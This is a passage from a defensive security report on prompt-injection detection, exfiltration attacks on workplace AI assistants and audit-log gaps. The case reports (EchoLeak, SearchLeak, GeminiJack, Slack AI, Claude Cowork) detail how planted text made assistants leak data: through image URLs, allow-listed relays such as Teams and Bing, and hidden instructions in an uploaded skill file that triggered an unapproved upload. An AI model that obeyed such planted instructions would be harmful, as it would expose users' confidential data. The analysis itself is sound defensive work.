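Biswas and Liu disagree about what a detector should catch, and published miss rates depend partly on that choice. Biswas left out planted requests for ordinary tasks, such as recommending a book, because a detector is arguably right to score them as harmless. Liu counted such unrelated tasks as injections and found that PIGuard caught 93 percent of them, while no other detector or model caught more than 39 percent. If the test is whether the requester has authority, a stranger's planted request for a book recommendation is an injection, because a stranger has no authority to ask the engineer's assistant for anything. But a company mainly worried about leaks may not want an alarm for it.

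### Present in the text, active in the answer

A detector may flag an injection that the model ignores. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) examined this with five methods that read a model's internal activity. The tests used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, with 2,000 attacks for each and 1,000 harmless texts for comparison. Some attacks were in support tickets that the model had to summarise. A separate AI model judged that Qwen followed the planted instruction in 800 cases and Gemma in 569.

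The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What it looks for | Qwen: obeyed | Qwen: not obeyed | Gemma: obeyed | Gemma: not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Signs of an injection in the model's state at the end of the prompt | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
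| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts in the model's activity | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention shifting away from the trusted instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | Document text that resembles system instructions internally | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the model has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

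PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones, while the other three detectors did the reverse. A blatant attack may leave a strong trace because the model recognises it, and that recognition may also help the model refuse. A subtler instruction may be harder to recognise but influence the answer more.

Gupta and Tembey also cite a 2026 study, *BASIS*, with a similar result. Its detector separated injected from clean texts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but the detector's scores predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A detector trained to predict success reached 0.953.

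The explanation remains tentative. Gupta and Tembey adapted methods designed for other settings, used one prompt format, and replaced some failed attacks with stronger ones. They acknowledge that the methods may partly respond to differences in wording, length or source. All five methods also need access to the model's internals.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at a low false positive rate. When Liu gave Sheltron the user's request as well as the tool output, its AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its recall at a 1 percent false positive rate fell from 20.1 to 9.0 percent. The overall ranking had improved, but injected and ordinary instructions were less well separated among the highest scores.

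In a leak investigation, a flag on a ticket is evidence that the ticket may contain an injection. Establishing that the model obeyed the injection requires other evidence, such as a replay of the request without the ticket.

### Causes of false alarms

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) examined a sample of false alarms on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. They sorted most of the sample into four groups.

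| Harmless text | Share of sampled false alarms |
|---|---|
| Technical instructions | 30% |
| Discussion of security or platforms | 26% |
| Words with several meanings | 20% |
| Creative writing or role-play | 16% |

Much of Fennimore's internal documentation falls into the first two groups, which make up more than half the sample. But the prompts came from a collection designed to provoke false alarms, so the percentages can't be used to predict the mix in real email or in Fennimore's files.

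A detector that Hashmi and colleagues trained on two sets of attacks flagged 65.2 percent of the NotInject prompts. After they added some of the prompts to its training data, it flagged 0.6 percent of the rest. Its F1 score on BIPIA fell slightly, from 0.770 to 0.730. Training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks helps, but the improvement may be smaller on documents that look less like NotInject. Fennimore could collect its own examples by having engineers label runbook steps and security notes that the detector flags by mistake.

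In the same study, the version of the detector meant for human review caught every attack in an NVIDIA collection of simulated tool outputs, but wrongly flagged 27.7 percent of the NotInject prompts. A version with a stricter threshold flagged 2.1 percent of the prompts but caught only 2.3 percent of the NVIDIA attacks. GPT-4.1 mini, a general language model asked to judge each text, caught 75.2 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the prompts at its default threshold. However, it scored lower than both versions of the detector on BIPIA, and it requires a call to an outside service for every text.

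### Deleting the suspicious part

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests removing injected instructions instead of flagging the whole text. DataFilter is an 8-billion-parameter model that takes the user's request and the untrusted text as input and outputs the text without any injections it detects. With GPT-4o as the assistant, DataFilter reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest standard attack from 42.5 percent to zero. The assistant completed 79.4 percent of harmless tasks with the filter and 81.4 percent without it.

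The detector needed the user's request to achieve this result. An earlier version that did not receive the request stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but it did so by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction. That version would delete most of Fennimore's runbook.

Even the final version of DataFilter made mistakes with procedures. In one AgentDojo task, a user wanted to add the ingredients for chocolate chip cookies to a shopping list, from a file that also contained a recipe for spaghetti carbonara. DataFilter deleted cooking instructions from the carbonara recipe, apparently including the steps to take the pan off the heat and pour in the eggs. This probably did no harm, because the user needed only the cookie ingredients. A missing runbook step could be far more serious, especially if the surrounding steps still made sense and the engineer couldn't tell that anything was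 missing.

DataFilter also failed to remove a real injection. A user asked the assistant to pay a bill that contained a planted order to transfer $30,000 in smaller amounts. The filter left the order in because it closely resembled the user's request. Checking whether the text served the request was not enough in this case. Better grounds for suspicion would have been the recipient's account, the size of the transfer, and the instruction to fill in missing details without asking the user.

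DataFilter missed 83 percent of attacks in a test with the search attack that Nasr and colleagues used against other defences. The attacks it missed often presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's task. Wang and colleagues treat this test as a worst case because the attacker knew how the system and its defence worked.

### Ten injections among 100,000 inputs

Suppose Fennimore's detector examines 100,000 messages and passages, 10 of which contain an injection, with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. These figures are invented, and the assumed performance is optimistic, since no detector in Liu's study reached 95 percent recall at that false positive rate on all three benchmarks.

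The detector would catch 9.5 injections on average and flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless inputs. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be

9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9) ≈ 0.0094

or about 0.9 percent. More than 99 of every 100 flags would be false alarms. At two minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 34 hours.

A flag still raises the chance that an input contains an injection from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. That might justify a closer look, but not calling the text an attack.

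Precision improves quickly as the false positive rate falls, if recall stays at 95 percent.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 49% |

Small tests cannot establish that a detector's false positive rate is very low. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless outputs in AgentDojo, but even if those outputs were a random sample, its actual false positive rate could be up to about 0.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 100,000 harmless inputs would produce about 900 false alarms.

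Fennimore could improve precision by examining only text that outsiders can write. If all ten injections were among 2,000 tickets, the same detector would raise about 20 false alarms and have a precision of about 32 percent. However, it would miss an injection in a runbook that an intruder had altered.

The company could also check each ticket once, when it arrives, instead of every time a search retrieves it. An employee could then investigate any flagged ticket before the assistant used it in an answer. But the detector cannot judge whether a ticket's instructions serve a user's request before the user has made it. Fennimore could run a second check once the request is known, before the assistant takes an action.

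### When to block, warn or log

Whether to block a flagged text depends on what a mistake would cost. If *P* is the precision, *H* the harm from letting an injection through and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless text, blocking is worthwhile on average when

*P* × *H* > (1 − *P*) × *F*

In the example with 100,000 inputs, *H* would have to be about 105 times *F*. If the model obeyed only one injection in fifty, a successful attack would have to do more than 5,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. For the 2,000 outside tickets, the ratio is only about 2 to 1 before allowing for injections the model ignores.

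The cost of a false alarm also depends on what Fennimore blocks. Removing a runbook passage during an outage could delay the engineer or make the procedure unsafe. Holding an outgoing email until the engineer has checked it might cost a few seconds. These differences suggest the following responses:

| Where the flag appears | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A runbook passage that the engineer may read | Log it, and leave the passage intact |
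| An outsider's ticket used in an answer to the engineer | Warn the engineer and show the suspicious text |
| A ticket the assistant has read before sending a message or operating a machine | Block the action until the engineer approves it |
| A customer's demand for the runbook | Log it, and rely on the permission filter to keep the runbook out |
| Security training material | Log it, unless the assistant is about to act on the quoted commands |

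A warning should identify the ticket and show the relevant passage, because a general notice about possible prompt injection gives the engineer nothing to check. Engineers may start to dismiss warnings that appear too often, so a detector with a precision near 1 percent should mostly write to the log.

A request for approval should show the action's recipient, content and effect, taken from the software that will carry it out, not from the model's explanation. For especially dangerous actions, such as starting a failover, Fennimore could require approval even if the detector has flagged nothing.

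An assistant should never give a text more authority, or be given more access itself, just because a detector did not flag the text. If a detector has the 2.1 percent recall that PIGuard had on AgentDojo, an unflagged ticket is almost as likely to contain an injection as an unchecked one.

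## Case reports from deployed workplace assistants

An assistant that only shows its answers to an employee can still leak a document's contents to a stranger, because the answers can contain links and images. When someone opens a link or a browser loads an image, the browser sends a request to another computer, whose operator can record the address requested. If the address includes a password or a sentence from a runbook, the operator receives that too. Since 2024, security researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft on workplace assistants from Slack, Microsoft and Google.

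### A link in Slack's answer

Slack AI uses messages in Slack, a workplace chat program, to answer questions. The security company PromptArmor tested it in August 2024. In the main example of PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a developer keeps an API key, a kind of password for programs, in a private channel that nobody else can read. An attacker with an account in the same Slack workspace creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there.

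Later, the developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search retrieves both messages, and the model follows the instructions in the attacker's message. It answers with what looks like an error message and a link for logging in again. The link leads to the attacker's website and contains the key in its URL. If the developer clicks it, the attacker can read the key in the website's logs.

The attacker never gained access to the private channel and did not need to know what was in it. The developer did not need to join the public channel where the attacker posted, because Slack lets every member of a workspace search all its public channels. Slack asked PromptArmor for more information, then concluded on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that this visibility was intended. Slack was right that the developer was allowed to see the attacker's message, but the flaw was that the assistant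 treated the message as instructions once the search had retrieved it.

PromptArmor published its report the next day, and Slack deployed a patch within hours (Slack, 2024). Slack said the attack required "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

Slack AI normally lists the messages behind an answer, but in this test it cited only the developer's own channel. In a second test, where the planted message produced an ordinary phishing link, it did cite the attacker's channel. Employees therefore could not rely on the list of sources to detect the attack.

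### EchoLeak and the missing click

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required neither a click nor an account. Copilot answers an employee's questions using their mailbox, files and chats. The attack began with an email, which could come from any outside address (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

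The employee did not have to do anything with the email, but Copilot had to retrieve it to answer a later question. Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so the researchers could not build a trigger for it as Chang and colleagues did in their experiments. Instead, they wrote one long email with sections on common office subjects, such as leave and training new staff, and repeated the instruction in each. The sections were indexed as separate passages, so they could match different questions. Ravia says this was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

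The email then had to get past four safeguards:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. It missed this one, which read like instructions to the employee.
- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every format for writing them.
- A content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images, excluded the attacker's server. It did allow a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from any address it receives, so the request went to Teams, which passed it on.
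- Copilot normally refers to the emails it has used. The planted text included a request to leave this one out.

The image's address contained whatever the model selected as the most sensitive information in its context. The browser loaded the image as soon as the answer appeared, which is why Ravia calls the attack "zero-click". An earlier version used SharePoint and worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

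The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far, the documents it had retrieved and the names of the user and the organisation. It could not expose other mailbox contents until a question brought them into the context. Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is close to the broad definition of a confused deputy.

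*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft had started fixing the flaw by April and completed the repairs on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

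Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an assistant in commercial use. That claim is too strong, because the only known use of EchoLeak is Aim Labs' demonstration, and PromptArmor had already demonstrated a theft from Slack AI. In a comment on Ravia's report that shares its title, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Unlike the earlier attacks, EchoLeak did not require the employee to click.

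### Ordering a new search

In June 2025, Noma Security reported a similar flaw, GeminiJack, in Google's Gemini Enterprise. An attacker could plant an instruction in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the attack started when an employee's search retrieved the planted text. The model then carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's.

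EchoLeak collected information that was already in the assistant's context. GeminiJack's instruction made the assistant run a further search, for example for emails from the sales department, and put the results in an image's URL. An employee could therefore trigger the theft of sales emails by asking about an unrelated subject.

Google confirmed receipt of the report in August and fixed the problem by November, and Noma published its findings on 8 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems. Google also separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness.

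Noma says that Google's repair addresses the confusion between instructions and content. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre has doubts about a complete fix, so it would be remarkable if the repair worked for every wording. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, which means outsiders cannot tell whether Google fixed the general problem or only closed the route that Noma had found.

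### A question that the attacker had already typed

SearchLeak, which the data security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, used a link rather than a planted document. Microsoft's Copilot Enterprise Search can take a question from a web address, so a link can open the search page with the question already filled in. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot treated this text as a prompt and ran it immediately. An employee who clicked the link in effect asked Copilot to find an email and put its subject line in the address of an image.

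This is an indirect injection because a stranger wrote the instruction. But the assistant received it as the user's own question, with the user's apparent authority. The instruction was never in the document collection, so Fennimore could scan every ticket and runbook without finding it. The link also led to a genuine Microsoft site, so software that blocks suspicious addresses would probably have let it through.

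The data left much as it had in EchoLeak, but through different gaps. Copilot converted image code into harmless text only after it had finished writing the answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the conversion. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives, so it delivered the subject line to the attacker.

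The attack that Varonis sets out step by step takes only a subject line, but some subject lines contain login codes that remain valid for several minutes. Varonis also lists salary information, acquisition plans and meeting notes as being at risk, based on what Copilot can search on an employee's behalf.

Microsoft's record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-42824*, rates it critical but scores it 6.5, which is medium on the standard scale. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the lower score to the click that the attack required. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

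The Next Web also reports that the same Varonis researcher, Dolev Taler, had used a prefilled link to attack the consumer version of Copilot. He reported that attack, called Reprompt, in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The prefilled link still worked as an entry point in the enterprise product when Varonis tested it.

### A file that the user uploads

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic assistant that works on files in folders that a user connects to it. Anthropic released it as a research preview in January 2026, and PromptArmor published an attack on it two days later. In the attack, described in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the user connects a folder of confidential property files and then uploads a document from the internet that appears to contain a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for Claude. The document also contains text formatted so that a person cannot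 see it.

When the user asked Cowork to analyse the files with the skill, the hidden text made it upload the largest one to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking the user for approval. Cowork runs its commands in a restricted environment that blocks most internet addresses, but Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, points out that the permitted addresses included Anthropic's own service. The hidden text supplied the attacker's access key, so the service stored the file in the attacker's account.

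The user gave the document some authority by asking Cowork to use the skill, but only for property analysis, not for sending files to a stranger. PromptArmor ran the demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, a malicious guide for software developers also made the larger Opus 4.5 upload customer records. PromptArmor does not say how many attempts either test took.

According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying weakness before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it. Anthropic advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it is unreasonable to expect non-programmers to recognise such actions, and published the attack before there was a fix.

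### The victim's own permissions

The table compares the five attacks.

| Case | Entry point | Permissions used | Data in reach | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Message in a public channel | The employee's | Private messages | Link that the employee clicks |
| EchoLeak | Email from outside | The employee's | Everything in Copilot's context | Image, by way of Teams |
| GeminiJack | Shared document, invitation or email | The employee's | Connected Google Workspace data | Image from the attacker's server |
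| Claude Cowork | File that the user uploads | The user's | Files in the connected folder | Upload to Anthropic's service |
| SearchLeak | Link that fills in the query | The employee's | Emails, meetings and files that Copilot can search | Image, by way of Bing |

None of these attacks required the assistant to retrieve a document that the victim was forbidden to read. In the notation used for Fennimore, the documents in the context satisfied

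*C* ⊆ *A*(*victim*)

The developer could read both the API key and the public message, and the Copilot user could read their own files and the attacker's email. Varonis says the attacker "effectively inherits" the victim's access, and Infosecurity Magazine describes the Workspace data that Gemini searched as authorised. A permission filter would therefore have let all of this text through even if every label were correct.

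The condition for participant-aware access control, which also covers the recipient, was not satisfied:

*C* ⊆ *A*(*victim*) ∩ *A*(*attacker*)

To enforce the rule, the software would have had to recognise the attacker as a recipient. An assistant that drafts an email can check the address in the "To" field before sending, but a browser's request for an image has no such field, and the software may not treat it as a message.

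Permissions limited how much an attacker could take. At Fennimore, an attack could reach the runbook if it targeted the on-call engineer, but not if it targeted a customer. Removing access that employees do not need would not have prevented these attacks, but attackers would have gained less from them.

### Closing the way out

In his comment on EchoLeak, Willison says this kind of theft requires three things: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents it. Fennimore cannot easily remove the first two, because its engineers need to ask about runbooks and tickets. It could more easily stop answers from loading images from unknown outside servers, which the engineers rarely need.

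Closing the outward channel prevents theft even when the other defences have failed. If the search retrieves the malicious ticket and the model follows its instructions, the runbook text appears only on the engineer's screen. P(effect) in the product of four probabilities for planted instructions is therefore zero for theft, however the attacker words the ticket.

Microsoft and Anthropic had both tried to close the channel, and in each case the data left through a service that the company itself ran:

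| Product | Outward restriction | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, in EchoLeak | Images only from listed sites | Teams fetched content from any address |
| Copilot Enterprise Search, in SearchLeak | Images only from listed sites | Bing fetched pictures from any address |
| Claude Cowork | Connections only to listed sites | Anthropic's service accepted files for any account |

Each list of permitted sites identified only the first computer to receive the data, and the attacker obtained the data through that computer. Varonis therefore advises companies to treat any permitted site that fetches user-supplied web addresses as a possible route for data to leak. For Cowork, the check would have to cover the account as well as the site, because the user and the attacker had accounts on the same service.

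Varonis recommends cleaning an answer as it is displayed, because SearchLeak got its data out before Copilot's safeguard took effect. At Fennimore, the simplest design would show the model's answer as plain text from the first word, without clickable links or images. The application could add links to the source documents itself, using the search system's records of which passages it retrieved, so the model would have no part in choosing an address. This would have stopped the links and images in four of the attacks. Cowork also needs limits on its network connections because it can run commands.

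People can also leak restricted information. The answer could include a request for the engineer to send the failover steps to an outside address, and an engineer in a hurry might comply. In Bhatt and colleagues' example, Alice revealed a revenue figure by sending a harmless-looking meeting date. Closing a channel also doesn't prevent false information in the answer.

Another option is to remove the untrusted text. Microsoft describes one way to do this in a notice to administrators: a control that keeps emails from external or untrusted domains out of Copilot's sources. It would have excluded the EchoLeak email but not the SearchLeak link, because the link itself contained the instruction. With the control on, Copilot can no longer summarise a customer's email. The equivalent at Fennimore would be to make the assistant ignore support tickets, which would probably make it much less useful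 to the engineers.

### Confidential emails without an attacker

Copilot also mishandled protected text in early 2026 without any prompt injection. Companies can set a data loss prevention policy that bars Copilot from processing emails and files with a chosen label, such as "Confidential". On 21 January, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using such emails anyway. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes advisory CW1226324 of 3 February, in which Microsoft attributes the problem to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

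By 10 February, Microsoft was distributing a fix. After the fix arrived, Office365ITPros created a confidential email about an invented project and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents.

In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the user had written the emails and that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. If that is right, the fault did not cause an exposure in the strict sense, because no restricted text reached a person without read permission. A separate rule about which documents the assistant may use had failed.

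That rule still matters because a user may not realise that a summary draws on a confidential email and may paste it into a message to someone else. The companies had also written their policies correctly, but the software did not apply them. Office365ITPros observes that Sent Items is an obvious place to test, since confidential messages regularly end up there. A company could run the same test itself by putting a labelled message in every folder and asking the assistant about each one.

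A Google fault from September 2025 is a clearer example of exposure without an attacker. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) reports that the Gemini Enterprise API, an interface that lets other programs use AI models, sent a limited number of responses to the wrong recipients. The fault affected only certain models from other companies, and only when the interface delivered responses piece by piece. A document filter could not have prevented it, because the error came at delivery and each response could have been proper for the person who asked.

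If a customer has a paragraph from the runbook, Fennimore should consider both a planted instruction and a delivery fault, which could produce the same result without leaving any suspicious text to find.

### Demonstrations and frequency

The finders, repairs and statements about abuse are as follows.

| Case | Found by | Repair | Known abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | PromptArmor | Patch on 20 August 2024 | Slack had no evidence of unauthorised access |
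| EchoLeak | Aim Labs | Server-side fix in May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| GeminiJack | Noma Security | Changes completed by November 2025 | Not stated in the press reports |
| Claude Cowork | PromptArmor | None when the attack became public | None described |
| SearchLeak | Varonis | Server-side fix by June 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
| Copilot's confidential emails | Customers | Configuration update in February 2026 | No attacker involved |

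Security firms with products or services to sell found all five injection flaws, so they had a reason to choose the most alarming example and describe the widest possible damage. Ravia's report recommends Aim Labs' own protective software, and PromptArmor's Slack report ends with an offer to monitor the AI products a company buys. The vendors' responses still suggest that the firms did not invent the flaws. Slack, Microsoft and Google all made repairs, and Microsoft gave two of the flaws official numbers, although vendors have reason to dispute false reports.

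A demonstration needs to succeed only once, and an attack that worked on the fortieth attempt can look the same on video as one that works every time. These reports omit the number of failed attempts, so readers cannot compare them with the success rates of Nasr and colleagues or with the figures in system cards. Readers also cannot tell from the number of published attacks how many products are vulnerable. A firm that broke all five assistants it examined could publish the same five reports as a firm that examined 500 and broke only five.

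Office365ITPros puts Copilot at 15 million paid seats, but calculating an abuse rate would also require the number of users whose data was stolen. Researchers' demonstrations do not count toward that number.

The vendors' statements are the only direct evidence about whether anyone exploited these flaws. Slack and Microsoft can examine server records that outsiders never see, but they have an interest in reassuring customers. The value of a "no evidence" statement depends on whether an attack would have left traces. An attacker could keep the EchoLeak email out of Copilot's references, so a victim would have had little reason to complain. However, Microsoft runs both Teams and Bing, either of which might have recorded unusual requests. Before treating Microsoft's statements as proof that nobody used the flaws, a customer would need to know which records the company searched, whether they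 included Copilot's audit fields, and how far back the records went.

Vendors have also acknowledged less well-known flaws that don't have memorable names. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records one on 7 May 2026, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* describes another, which is in the same technical class as SearchLeak.

Publication dates are a poor guide to whether flaws are becoming more common. The Next Web counts EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as three disclosures in six months, but EchoLeak became public in June 2025 and SearchLeak in June 2026. Even over that full year, an increase in disclosures could come from more researchers looking at Copilot. A product with few published flaws may have had less scrutiny. AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise*, an entry in a public survey of AI agents, lists GeminiJack but found no third-party testing.

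The cases are more useful to Fennimore as a list of tests to try. An engineer could submit a ticket containing a harmless instruction to include an image from a company-controlled test server, then ask the assistant about the ticket's subject. If the server receives a request, this channel for leaking data is open. If it receives nothing, the engineer still has to find out whether the search missed the ticket, the model did not follow the instruction, or the software blocked the image.

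## What operational logs record and leave out

Researchers have published attacks showing what they could make an assistant do, but a company has to examine its own assistant's logs to find out whether anyone has used similar attacks against its staff. Microsoft documents the log fields of Microsoft 365 Copilot in some detail, so we assume for now that Fennimore's engineers use Copilot to search the runbook and the tickets.

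Each time someone uses Copilot, it adds a record to the company's audit log, usually covering one prompt and its response. The record identifies the user, the time and the application, and includes a list called AccessedResources. The table gives Microsoft's field definitions as of February 2026 and describes what each field leaves unclear.

| Field | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
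| AccessedResources | The files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed for the request | Which passages the model received, and whether the answer used them |
| SensitivityLabelId | The sensitivity label on an accessed item | Who was allowed to read the item |
| PolicyDetails | The policy that blocked or restricted access to an item | Whether another policy should have applied |
| Status | Whether Copilot's action on an item succeeded | Whether the action was appropriate |
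| JailbreakDetected | Whether Microsoft's software detected an attack in a user's message | Who wrote the text, and whether it had any effect |
| XPIADetected | Whether Microsoft's software detected an injection in an accessed item | Whether the model followed it |

If an engineer asks how long a failover takes, the record might show that Copilot read the runbook successfully. It would not show whether the model received the paragraph on timing or the one that names the administrator account, because it lists documents, not passages.

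The log fields can also help a company find faults that involve no attacker. When Copilot was processing confidential emails against company policy in early 2026, an administrator could have looked for records in which Copilot had read an email labelled "Confidential" and the PolicyDetails field was empty. That search would have worked only if the faulty software still logged its actions correctly.

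### Two classifier verdicts

The JailbreakDetected and XPIADetected flags report the output of classifiers, according to a Microsoft announcement about its security product Defender. JailbreakDetected covers attacks in the user's own message, and XPIADetected covers "cross-prompt injection", Microsoft's term for indirect injection. Microsoft published a playbook for investigators in June 2026. According to TechInformed, the playbook describes a true JailbreakDetected value as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. An engineer who pastes in an attack from a security lesson and asks for an explanation could trigger this flag.

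A false XPIADetected value needs even more careful interpretation, because it means only that the classifier did not flag the text, and detectors can miss most attacks of an unfamiliar kind. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier, so a flag based on the classifier's result would have been false for that email. Microsoft says Copilot ignores the compromised instructions once it detects an injection in a document. If that protection works as described, a true value mostly marks attacks that failed, and the successful ones are among the records marked false.

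The second flag's coverage is also unclear. The Defender announcement describes it only for SharePoint files, while the field definition refers to any resource that Copilot accessed. Before relying on the flag for emails or tickets, Fennimore would have to plant a harmless test instruction in an email or ticket and see what the log records.

If an engineer pasted in a forum note containing a planted command and a classifier caught it, the classifier would presumably set JailbreakDetected on the engineer's own message. The documented fields don't show whether text was pasted, or whether a link filled in the question, as in SearchLeak.

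### Missing fields and changed definitions

The November 2025 version of Microsoft's field definitions did not include Status or XPIADetected. In that version, PolicyDetails applied when Copilot "referred to a policy", but the February 2026 version limits it to cases where a policy blocked or restricted access. Someone reading an old record by the new definition could think a policy had blocked access when Copilot had only consulted it. A version of Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* with sample records from December 2023 has no PolicyDetails, Status or detection flags.

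XPIADetected exists in practice. A community query in KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reads it from the Copilot table in Sentinel, Microsoft's system for searching security logs. The query keeps only records where the value is true, so it would return nothing for a month without detections or for a month before the field existed. Fennimore should count true, false and missing values separately. According to Microsoft, the Sentinel table also has columns for the log format and schema version, which can help explain why a value is missing.

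### Finding the prompt and the answer

Microsoft's compliance guide says that the audit log captures prompts and responses, but Microsoft's playbook, as quoted by TechInformed, says "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." The sample records support the playbook, because each message appears only as an ID number and a marker for prompt or response. Microsoft (2026) calls this design "metadata-first", and Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* attributes it to privacy and security. According to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a row shows that a conversation happened and which files it touched.

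The text of prompts and responses is stored in the user's mailbox. Investigators can search for it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting legal evidence. They can also read it in an activity viewer if they belong to a group with permission to see content. Communication compliance, another tool, displays the full text of messages that match a policy. Microsoft limits it to people who have one of three roles and whom their company has named as reviewers of that policy. Microsoft also offers an API that exports prompts, responses and accessed resources together.

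According to Microsoft, the stored responses include links as well as text, so they could preserve the kind of link that carried the API key out of Slack. They do not contain the passages that the model read. To see what a malicious ticket contained when the model read it, an investigator needs the ticket itself, which its author may have edited since. Microsoft offers a retention label that keeps the exact version of each file Copilot refers to, but an administrator has to configure it beforehand.

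Retention periods also limit what an investigator can recover. Microsoft keeps audit records for 180 days by default, though the period depends on the company's licence and settings. With the default setting, a company that read about EchoLeak when it became public on 11 June 2025 could look back only to 13 December 2024. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January, so the records would cover the weeks before the report but not any earlier abuse.

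### File accesses that the log missed

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was trying to generate log entries to test one of the company's features when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without listing it in the audit record. He then found that users could cause this omission deliberately, for any file they could open, by the way they asked for the summary. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives the example of a departing employee who gathers documents for a competitor and leaves no trace of having read them.

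The fault removed evidence of file access, which matters to companies that must prove who has seen personal or medical data. It did not give anyone access to new files.

Korman reported it to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed the company trying to reproduce the problem. In August, Microsoft told him that it would finish the fix on the 17th and that he could publish from the 18th. It rated the flaw "important" but did not assign it a CVE number, explaining that it reserves these for critical flaws or cases where customers have to act. On 14 August, it told him that it had no plans to inform customers. Pistachio adds that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

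*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test run after Microsoft's fix, using the kind of request that had previously left files out of the audit record. This time the record listed the files. This single test shows that the fix worked for that request, but other wordings could still cause omissions.

Korman argues that any company using Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incomplete log. The omission could happen by accident, and Microsoft's rating shows that it took the fault seriously. But Pistachio does not report how often this happened, and nobody outside Microsoft can say what share of accesses the fault affected. Korman could no longer produce a screenshot of an accidental case because Copilot had shortened his chat history.

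A company could look for omissions in its audit records by comparing them with the responses saved in users' mailboxes, as long as it still has both. If a response summarises the runbook but the matching audit record lists no file, the audit record is probably incomplete.

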